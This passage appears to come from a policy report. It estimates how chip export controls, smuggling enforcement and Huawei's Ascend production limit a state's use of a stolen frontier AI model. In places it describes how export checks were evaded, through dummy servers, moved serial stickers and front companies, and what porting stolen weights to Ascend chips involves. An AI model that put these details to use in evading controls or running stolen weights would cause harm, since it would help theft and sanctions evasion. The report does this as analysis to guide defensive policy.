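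China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and of breaking understandings between the two countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States enforced the rule (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). BIS may consider import restrictions or tighter licensing for host countries that tolerate evasion (Legal 500, *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips*, 2026). Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

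Washington may not enforce the rule strictly. ChinaTalk reports that a week after BIS issued it, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang under pressure from President Trump. The reinstatement also makes Nvidia more likely to resume its licensed H200 sales. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) contrasts robust enforcement with a policy of trading controls away in deals with Beijing, and considers a middle path more likely than either. If a middle path means granting some licences and interpreting the recommender exception fairly generously, the gross loss from a crackdown after a theft would be roughly 200,000 to 500,000 H100e.

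### Whether a thief would use rented servers

A state that stole a frontier model would probably not run it on somebody else's computers, because the owner of a data centre controls the hardware and could let American investigators examine it. Another intelligence service might copy the weights, and the original developer might get enough evidence to identify its model. If worries about American intelligence already affect where Chinese companies rent ordinary servers, a state would have much stronger reasons to keep stolen weights at home.

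Some evidence suggests that a thief might use computing power abroad despite the risk. The Carnegie Endowment counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. They may accept the risk for less sensitive work, or because they cannot get good chips in China. A thief might also use a data centre abroad that a Chinese company owns and staffs, which would be safer than renting from Oracle. But the hacking team described earlier needs only 40 to 400 H100e, so it has no reason to take the risk.

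A thief could also run the stolen model in China to produce training examples, then use them to train a new model on rented servers in Malaysia. Those servers would never hold the stolen weights, and the examples would look much like any other training data. Cutting remote access could directly obstruct this approach if the new model is large enough to need more chips than the thief can spare at home.

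In other cases the effect is indirect. If Chinese companies lose access to 228,000 H100e abroad, they have to cancel some work or move it onto chips in China, where it competes with the stolen model for computing power. That loss is about a tenth of the lower estimate of compute inside China. The government could still give the stolen model priority, in which case most of the shortage would fall on other users.

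Companies rent abroad largely to train frontier models, which takes large clusters of fast chips. If they had to move this work home, they would compete mostly for smuggled Nvidia chips and the better Huawei ones, leaving many H20s free to run a stolen model. Cutting remote access would therefore hamper a thief that wanted to do heavy further training or AI research much more than one that only wanted to run the model.

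Cutting remote access might even make a stolen model valuable for longer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the restrictions to widen the gap between Chinese and American models in the near term. If the loss of rented chips increased the Chinese lag from seven months to nine, China would have eight months instead of six to exploit a model stolen on the day of its release. ChinaTalk asks whether losing overseas compute will lead to more attempts to steal weights, and having more time to use a stolen model would give China more reason to try.

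## Allowing for smuggling

A Chinese company that loses its servers in Johor, or its supply of licensed H200s, can try to buy smuggled chips instead. Smuggling therefore replaces part of the compute that any other measure removes, but it is also a source of compute that the US government could reduce through better enforcement. Both effects are hard to measure because most of the public evidence comes from smugglers who were caught.

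### How a server reaches a Chinese buyer

The largest case concerns the California server maker Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert its servers to China. They were Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Only Sun has admitted any of the allegations. The account below comes mainly from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, which summarises the indictment.

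According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, to order servers as if for its own use. False documents persuaded Supermicro's compliance staff that Company-1 was the real customer. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its Taiwan facilities and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

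On paper, the servers were still in Company-1's warehouses, so the group needed something to show inspectors. Prosecutors say it set up thousands of non-working dummy servers. Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers during an audit in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). At the usual eight chips per server, 2,107 real servers would have held nearly 17,000 chips. The Commerce Department sent an inspector in December. The day before, a surveillance camera filmed Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies. Sun then answered the inspector's questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

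Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say most went to China, but they give a figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went there. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Company-1 was based in Thailand and that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving banned Nvidia hardware.

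The trade is fairly open inside China, because selling US-controlled chips is not a crime there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites 2024 press investigations in which the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. That many chips would be enough for the 100-person hacking team described earlier, even if the stolen model were several times the size of Mistral Large 4.

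### What the courts have established

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Liaw's trial had moved from November to March 2027, but EconoTimes now reports that he is due in court on 3 May 2027, so the trial may have been delayed again. Chang remains at large in Taiwan.

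Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Sun's plea is good evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove Liaw's guilt or show how many chips reached China.

| Case | Alleged diversion | H100e | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Up to $2.5 billion of servers | 141,000 | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
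| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | 111,000 | Criminal investigation |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| Taiwanese B300 case | 74 servers | About 1,500 | Nine people indicted in August |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s | 126 | Four people charged |

The H100e figures are Epoch AI's, except for the Taiwanese case, which assumes eight chips per server. The cases vary widely in size, and Hao Global, the one with the firmest evidence of delivery, accounts for well under 1 per cent of the total. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American prosecutions, which have so far produced guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence. The Western Journal's *DOJ Announces Charges Against 3 Chinese Men Accused of Trying to Smuggle* reports that officials blocked two later shipments in the Janford case, one containing ten supercomputers with H100s and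 the other 50 H200s.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, operates real data centres, which makes diversion harder to prove than in the Supermicro case. Bloomberg, cited by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia's records listed the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may be in China, but they could also be in storage or with a buyer elsewhere. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

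The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and the next month Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Commerce did not add Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. These were its first additions to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with American export controls.

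The listing of Megaspeed may do very little. In HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), Chris McGuire objects that it omits the rule extending American controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Megaspeed could therefore keep receiving foreign-made chips that no other rule covers, and he says the listing has "ZERO effect". He may be right about the effect, but the gap is narrower than his objection suggests. BIS's November rule already requires licences for most chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The listing also came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. These are reasons not to credit the listing with denying China another 111,000 H100e.

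### How much gets through

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate comes from two models. One starts from chips that disappeared from legitimate supply chains, and the other from the market for smuggled chips in China.

The diversion model begins with a list of allegations from indictments and the press, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from Supermicro and Megaspeed. Epoch AI lowers the total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may have gone elsewhere, then raises it to allow for smuggling that nobody has discovered. In simplified form,

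$$S = \frac{A \times r}{d}$$

where *A* is the alleged diversion, *r* the share of it that really reached China and *d* the detection rate, the share of smuggling that comes to light. The model's median result is 530,000 H100e and its median detection rate is about 25 per cent, which together imply that *r* is about 0.47. If *r* stays there and only the detection rate changes, the results are as follows.

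| Share of smuggling detected | Smuggled by the end of 2025, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 170,000 |

This covers most of the model's 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate accounts for most of the uncertainty. Epoch AI gives a range for that rate of 10 to 80 per cent in its main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

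The median rests on analogies with other crimes. According to the studies Epoch AI relies on, about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud is detected. Epoch AI expects investigators to find a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That seems reasonable, but it is little help in estimating smuggling in the most recent years. The Supermicro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, and prosecutors did not announce charges until March 2026. Much of the smuggling that took place in 2025 may be discovered later. Since two cases dominate the list, the true total also depends heavily on whether another network as large remains undiscovered.

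The resale model multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Taking 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, roughly the geometric midpoints of those ranges, gives 120,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own imports, and Epoch AI estimates that vendors handle about 82 per cent of the trade. Dividing by 0.82 raises the total to about 146,000. The full model, which also covers 2025, has a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

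Epoch AI then averages the two models, giving more weight to the diversion side. The averaged range starts at 290,000, higher than the low end of either model. Averaging reduces uncertainty only if the models' errors are at least partly independent, and both models draw on some of the same reported deals. Treating 200,000 as possible would be safer.

#### Rival estimates

The table sets the CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates used earlier beside Epoch AI's, giving medians as Epoch AI reports them.

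| | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Total to the end of 2025, H100e | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90% range for the total | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in number of chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s and B300s, each with more than twice the computing power of an H100, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. Epoch AI's mix is probably closer to the truth, at least for 2025, because the Supermicro indictment and the *Financial Times*'s reporting both point to a large share of these newer Blackwell chips. The agreement on chip counts is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figure and Epoch AI's resale model borrows CNAS's method.

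As a rough check, the customs-based estimate described earlier implies that a tenth of the world's AI compute, or about 2 million H100e, was in China at the end of 2025. Subtracting the 460,000 that China bought legally and the 904,000 that it made leaves about 640,000 for smuggling, which is very near Epoch AI's median. But an error of one percentage point in China's share would change the remainder by 200,000, and customs records are unreliable for goods that were falsely declared.

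According to Epoch AI's figures, smuggled compute tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100e a year, while the number of smuggled chips rose by only two-thirds. Most of the growth came from chips becoming more powerful. As Nvidia's products improve, smugglers can deliver more compute with the same number of chips.

### The H20 ban of 2025

In April 2025, BIS restricted exports of the H20, which cut off China's main legal supply of AI chips until Washington lifted the restriction in July. Those three months are the nearest thing to an experiment on how smugglers respond to tighter controls.

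The *Financial Times* found that smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in China during those months. One reseller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million of that. Epoch AI estimates the total at about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, and assumes that 55 per cent were B200s.

China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the ban, or nearly 1.5 million chips. If it bought them at a steady rate over about 15 months, a three-month ban prevented it from buying a fifth as many, or nearly 300,000 chips worth almost $3.6 billion. The table compares that loss with the smuggled chips, using a memory speed of 8 trillion bytes per second for the B200 and 4 trillion for the H20 and the other smuggled chips.

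| | H20s lost in three months | Smuggled chips sold | Smuggled as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | $3.6 billion | $1 billion | 28% |
| Number of chips | 300,000 | 24,000 | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 44,000 H100e | 44,000 H100e | 100% |
| Memory speed, trillion bytes per second | 1.2 million | 150,000 | 12% |

Smugglers appear to have replaced all the computing power lost to the ban, as measured in H100e. They replaced only about an eighth of it as measured by memory speed, which matters more for running a stolen model. The two measures differ because smugglers brought in fast processors suited to training, while the ban had removed a much larger number of slow ones with good memory.

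Only the extra smuggling that the ban caused should count towards *s*, the proportion of a loss that China replaces, so none of these shares is an estimate of it. That extra smuggling is hard to isolate. The *Financial Times* gave no comparable figure for the months before the ban, and Epoch AI's quarterly figures cannot supply one, because Epoch raised its limit on each vendor's sales during the ban to fit the newspaper's report. The B200 was also a new product that buyers would have wanted anyway. The AI Diffusion Rule was due to start restricting shipments to Southeast Asia on 15 May, which gave smugglers there another reason to hurry and may help to explain why so many Supermicro servers moved in the weeks before. Some of those servers may also be in the *Financial Times*'s billion dollars, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

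It is also unclear how smuggling changed after the ban. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the US lifted the ban, which suggests that the ban had increased demand. But China then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch AI could not tell whether smuggling recovered.

The episode does show that smugglers can sell at least $1 billion of chips in a quarter. If half of those sales would have happened without the ban, the extra smuggling came to 22,000 H100e a quarter, or 88,000 a year. A new ban on licensed H200s could remove 280,000 to 380,000 H100e a year if Nvidia had resumed sales at its old pace. Extra smuggling on the same scale would replace 23 to 31 per cent of that. The figure of half is a guess, but an *s* near 0.3 seems more plausible for the first year than one near 1.

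#### The price of a smuggled chip

Epoch AI says that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In three reported deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips each, buyers paid $48,000 to $51,500 per H100e, which is $14,000 to $17,500 more than the H100's release price of $34,000.

The chips sold during the H20 ban cost less for the same computing power, about $23,000 per H100e, because a B200 gives more arithmetic per dollar. If smugglers charged 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, the premium made up $7,600 to $11,400 of that. These figures are rough, since Epoch AI seems to have inferred some chip counts from dollar values. They also do not show whether the ban pushed prices up.

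Smuggling adds roughly $8,000 to $17,000 to the price of each H100e, so the $15,000 in the invented example at the start of this report was towards the expensive end. A state that smuggled in 300,000 H100e a year would pay an extra $2.4 to $5.1 billion. Chinese brokers would keep some of that money, so the cost to the country would be lower than the cost to the companies that bought the chips.

### What more enforcement could deny

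Smuggling probably won't continue at its 2025 pace in 2027, because the alleged Supermicro network has been broken up, Nvidia no longer sells to Megaspeed, and BIS has introduced its five-country licence rule. The baseline should account for these changes. A reasonable range for smuggling under today's rules is the 120,000 to 310,000 H100e a year used earlier to update China's total, though Epoch AI's figure for 2025 was higher.

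Suppose that new enforcement starts to work after *m* months and then reduces smuggling by a share *e*, after allowing for the new routes that smugglers find. In the first year it denies

$$M = S_{\text{year}} \times e \times \frac{12 - m}{12}$$

| | 120,000 H100e a year | 310,000 H100e a year |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter less smuggling after 3 months | 22,500 | 58,000 |
| Half as much smuggling after 6 months | 30,000 | 78,000 |
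| Half as much smuggling after 12 months | None | None |

Even 78,000 H100e is only about 3 per cent of the compute inside China. Enforcement has a larger effect when combined with another measure, because it also limits how much of the compute that measure removes can be replaced by smugglers.

#### More investigators and informants

Investigators took about two years from opening the Megaspeed inquiry to blacklisting the company. Faster work could stop later shipments, though it would not recover chips already shipped. On Epoch AI's figures, the Supermicro network moved up to 70,000 H100e a year. Closing a network of that size a year sooner would deny at most 70,000 H100e, and less if its customers found another supplier.

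Informants might expose such networks sooner than inspectors do. The Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill then needed the House's approval. It would give BIS 120 days to set up a system for receiving tips and require it to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible one. Schemes like Supermicro's involve warehouse staff, shippers and brokers, any of whom might inform for such a reward. However, an employee of a front company in Thailand may doubt that American anti-retaliation rules would protect them, and whistleblowers would receive nothing if the government could not collect the fine.

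#### Location verification

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether they had gone to a forbidden destination. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By November, negotiators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December.

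The most demanding method would have each chip reply to a signal from a server in a known place. Because nothing travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the distance between them:

$$\text{distance} \leq \frac{c \times t}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* the time between signal and reply. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can be at most 750 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be in China. The reply has to carry a digital signature that only that chip can produce, or an accomplice's computer in Johor could answer on its behalf.

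Dummy servers would have failed this test immediately. Smugglers could still keep a chip offline, and the seller would then know only that it had stopped responding. But if thousands of one customer's chips stopped responding within weeks of delivery, the seller could refuse the next order. In Epoch AI's model, verification would raise the detection rate, and would do so before the customer had bought $2.5 billion worth of servers.

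The committee's text of the Chip Security Act is weaker than the location verification mandate its backers describe in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. It lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic audits. Companies may also be able to count their existing security practices, and Commerce can waive some requirements, according to ZDNet Korea.

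The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, replies that Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do it. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is second-hand, but a company that designs these chips seems able to measure a delay. Protecting the signing key from an owner with plenty of time and money is harder.

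Another objection is that the bill requires too little. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, which gives smugglers time to prepare. The Supermicro case supports this, since the group was allegedly moving stickers the day before the government's inspector arrived. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also criticises the deadline, which gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The requirement would apply to chips exported from then on, so if Congress passes the bill in December 2026, it might have no effect on smuggling until the end of 2027. If the bill would pass even without a theft, it also belongs in the baseline, and only faster or stricter implementation would count as a response to theft.

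#### Duties on sellers

Companies that sell servers already check their customers, and the Supermicro case shows how those checks can fail. Supermicro's compliance team sent auditors, but prosecutors say a member of the company's board was helping to deceive them. Checks by a second company might have worked better. Nvidia knows how many chips it supplies to each server maker and can require customers to show that their machines are running, so a rule could make Nvidia responsible for reconciling the number of chips supplied with the number shown to be running.

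Nvidia already does some of this. Epoch AI quotes reporting that a Chinese appliance company's order for $120 million worth of servers was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips in that order as smuggled. An inspection just after installation doesn't stop anyone from moving the servers later, so a useful duty would have to be ongoing. The Chip Security Act would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion, which could alert the government sooner to cases like Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips.

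#### Licences for transit countries

In the Los Angeles case that EconoTimes describes, the paperwork named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. It appeared valid because exports to those countries did not then need a licence. BIS has since closed that route for most buyers by requiring licences, and it could extend the requirement to other countries if smugglers moved there.

Each extension would probably catch less than the last. Licences help against a front company that declares its goods and lies about who will use them, but not against smugglers who misdescribe the goods. In a Houston case, for example, a warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN. A smuggler might also set up the front company in the United States to use the November rule's exemption for American recipients. Janford Realtor, the alleged buyer in the Tampa case, was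 an American company on paper. Suppliers' monthly reports would expose such a buyer only if someone checked whether it had a data centre for the chips.

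## Estimating what Chinese-made chips can replace

A Chinese company that can no longer import, rent or smuggle Nvidia's chips can buy chips made in China instead. Most of these chips belong in the baseline. Chinese chips reduce marginal denial only if a new control leads factories to make more of them or their owners to get more computing power from them.

### The leading designs

Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. Its 2026 lineup adds two versions of the Ascend 950, with the same processor but different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts, which depends mostly on arithmetic, and used slower memory that is easier to get in China. The 950DT, due in the last quarter, has faster memory for generating text. The specifications below come from Epoch AI (2026) and Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025).

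| Chip | Peak arithmetic, trillion operations per second | Memory, gigabytes | Memory speed, trillion bytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910C | 752 (16-bit) | 128 | 3.2 |
| Huawei 950PR | 1,000 (8-bit), 2,000 (4-bit) | 128 | 1.6 |
| Huawei 950DT | 1,000 (8-bit), 2,000 (4-bit) | 144 | 4 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 (16-bit), 1,979 (8-bit) | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B300 | 5,000 (8-bit), 13,500 (4-bit) | 288 | 8 |

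A 910C counts as 0.76 H100e, and either 950 counts as about half an H100e. The newer chips are slower because Huawei used less silicon in them, probably so that Chinese factories could make them with fewer defects.

Nvidia's Rubin generation does 4-bit arithmetic about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's 950, and its memory transfers 22 trillion bytes per second. Huawei hopes its 960DT, which should have about twice the computing power of the 950, will narrow the gap. In September it moved the chip's launch from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* (2026).

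Because memory speed limits text generation with a model like Mistral Large 4, a 950DT on paper generates about 20 per cent more text than an H100, although it counts as only half of one. A 950PR generates less than half as much as an H100. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Perhaps it compares the 950PR's 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed, which is about the same.

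Ascend chips also fall further short of their rated speed than Nvidia's do. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C reached about 60 per cent of the H100's performance, rather than the 76 per cent expected from its specifications.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, a dollar buys the same memory speed from either company, but arithmetic costs about $40,000 per H100e from Huawei and $16,000 from Nvidia. The chips smuggled during the H20 ban cost about $23,000 per H100e, which is less than Huawei's price, so a company that wants to train models still has good reason to smuggle.

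#### Other Chinese designers

The market research firm IDC counted about 2 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026 (Baptista and Pan, 2026, *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*). Huawei supplied 28 per cent of them. Alibaba's T-Head supplied 7 per cent, Cambricon 5 and Baidu's Kunlunxin 4, or about 320,000 chips for these three firms combined.

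Most of these chips are weak. T-Head's chips have averaged 0.15 H100e each, based on ChinaTalk's figures. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 has about 80 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's A100, or 0.25 H100e. If all three companies' chips are worth 0.15 to 0.25 H100e each, the companies shipped a total of only 50,000 to 80,000 H100e in six months. Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Chan (2026), but IDC's figures imply that it shipped only about 100,000 by the end of June.

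IDC also counted 678,000 Nvidia chips, a surprisingly high number for a period when Nvidia delivered almost no H200s and Jensen Huang put its share of the Chinese market at zero. IDC did not say which products it counted or whether it included smuggled chips. The chips would provide about 100,000 H100e of computing power if they were all H20s and 1.7 million if they were all B300s, so shares of chips shipped are a very rough guide to shares of computing power.

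### Making up for weak chips with larger clusters

Huawei compensates for its chips' weakness by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its 910C chips, while Nvidia's comparable GB200 system links 72 chips. Huawei's system performs about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly 1.8 times as many as Nvidia's, but Tom's Hardware reports that it draws nearly four times the power. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) calculates that Nvidia's best Blackwell servers do 2.5 times as much arithmetic per watt.

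A 910C draws 700 watts, the same as an H100, but delivers less computing power, so it uses about 920 watts per H100e. A B300 draws 1,200 watts, or about 480 per H100e. If BIS refused all remote-access licences instead of granting a quarter of them, China would lose 228,000 H100e. Replacing that would take 300,000 910Cs and 210 megawatts, about 100 megawatts more than B300s would use, excluding cooling and networking. China has several times America's generating capacity, so the extra electricity would make substitution more expensive but probably wouldn't limit it.

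The CloudMatrix's chips are harder to network than Nvidia's. Nvidia connects 72 chips with copper in one rack, and each can send data at 900 gigabytes per second, even when all of them send at once. The CloudMatrix fills 16 racks, so it needs optical links between them, and each chip gets only 400 gigabytes per second. The extra switches and optical parts use power and floor space, and they break down more often than a single rack does.

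Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips. Each can send 1,000 gigabytes per second into the network, but data for a distant chip has to pass through several shared links, any of which may be congested. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how much this slows the system down.

A stolen model might suit such a network fairly well. If it is a mixture of experts, its operators can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip holds only a few and the messages between them are small. Huawei says customers have deployed more than 1,000 super-nodes built from 910Cs, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). At 384 chips each, that would be about 384,000 chips. This is plausible, since Epoch AI estimates Huawei had made about 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025.

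### How much Huawei makes

The most widely cited forecasts date from late 2025. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire 2025), a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) article, compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's. McGuire based his median case on the higher public estimates, then doubled every number to create a deliberately generous case, in which Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's chips would provide only 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027.

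IFP estimated that Huawei would produce 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for American companies. The lower figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which expected manufacturing bottlenecks to cut Huawei's output, and the higher one comes from Bloomberg, which expected output to grow.

| Forecast for 2026 | Huawei's output, H100e | Compared with | Huawei's share |
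|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, cited by IFP | 235,000 | All US-designed AI chips, 26 million H100e | 1% |
| Bloomberg, cited by IFP | 606,000 | All US-designed AI chips, 26 million H100e | 2% |
| CFR, median case | 630,000 | Nvidia's chips, about 32 million H100e | 2% |
| CFR, generous case | 1.27 million | Nvidia's chips, about 32 million H100e | 4% |

IFP rates the B300 by its 4-bit speed, which makes it worth 3.8 H100e. Its 8-bit speed would make it worth 2.5 H100e, and using that rate to convert IFP's figures would understate Huawei's output by a third.

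The shares also have different denominators. McGuire counted only Nvidia's chips, while IFP also counted those of Google, Amazon, AMD and Intel. IFP's figure of 6.89 million covers chips that American companies design, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan, though Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, described it to the Senate as American production. IFP also assumes that a quarter of the chips not sold to China go to American partners.

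IDC's figures make SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026, the lowest, look too low. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first half of the year, equal to at least 289,000 H100e if they were all 950s or 910Cs. Unless a large share were older, weaker models, that is already more than SemiAnalysis forecast for the whole year. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026, 880,000 H100e, lies between McGuire's two cases. If it is right, the earlier update of China's stock underestimated Huawei's contribution, and the total inside China is about 2.9 to 3.1 million H100e instead of 2.2 to 2.7 million.

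A thief does not need to match Nvidia's output to run a stolen model, so Huawei's output matters even though McGuire makes a good case that Huawei is not catching up. In his generous scenario, Huawei's output rises from 1.27 million H100e in 2026 to about 2 million in 2027, even as it halves as a share of Nvidia's. That increase alone exceeds the gross loss from any of the remote-access measures considered earlier.

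### Moving a stolen model onto Ascend chips

Besides chips, the thief needs software that performs the model's calculations. Any software stolen with the model will probably be written for the chips its developer used. If those were Nvidia's, the software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, but Huawei's chips use a different one, CANN.

Engineers have to replace the low-level routines that carry out each calculation on the chip. Huawei has connected CANN to common tools such as PyTorch and vLLM, so standard calculations may need little new code, but a model with an unusual design will need more. Developers often describe CANN as unstable and poorly documented, according to Blablová and Rahman, and Huawei has sent teams to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them convert their code. The 950 series should be easier to program than the 910C because it supports CUDA's way of organising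 calculations.

The 910C also lacks built-in support for the 8-bit floating-point format in which developers often store weights. Converting Mistral Large 4 to 16 bits would double its size to 2,100 gigabytes, so holding it would take at least 17 of the chips instead of nine. The thief could instead convert the weights to 8-bit whole numbers, though this might make the model less accurate. The 950 series can use the 8-bit floating-point format directly.

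The engineers then decide which chips hold which parts of the model, to minimize the data crossing the slow parts of the network. If they use 950PRs to read prompts and 950DTs to generate text, they also have to move the record of each conversation from the 950PRs to the 950DTs. For a 20,000-token conversation, the record is about 2 gigabytes, which takes 2 milliseconds to move at the SuperPoD's full speed and longer on a congested network.

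Finally, they have to check the results, because small errors in a routine can make a model worse without making it fail. The simplest test is to run the same prompts on a few Nvidia chips, which China has, and compare the answers. Tuning for speed can take longer, and it matters a great deal. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia system generated nearly five times as much text with one software framework as with another.

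#### Evidence from DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, and Huawei's whole range of Ascend super-nodes could run it from the first day. Alibaba and Tencent offered it on their clouds within hours. Huawei's engineers had worked with DeepSeek before the release, so the quick launch doesn't show how long porting takes. But it shows that Ascends can run a leading Chinese model as a commercial service. DeepSeek also plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times.

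A thief would have Huawei's help but not the original developer's. It would also have to tell Huawei's engineers how the stolen model works, which increases the risk of a leak. The one month of set-up time assumed earlier is reasonable for Nvidia chips but probably too short for Ascends, for which two or three months is a safer guess. The thief could run the model on H20s and smuggled chips in the meantime, so porting it to Ascends would delay large-scale use much more than first use.

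Chinese chips have done much worse at training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman found that developers had trained over 90 per cent of 130 language models released between 2017 and 2024 on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent planned to run models on Huawei's chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Chinese chips can therefore replace much of the hardware a thief would use to run a stolen model, but far less of what it would use for heavy further training.

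### Whether tighter controls speed up substitution

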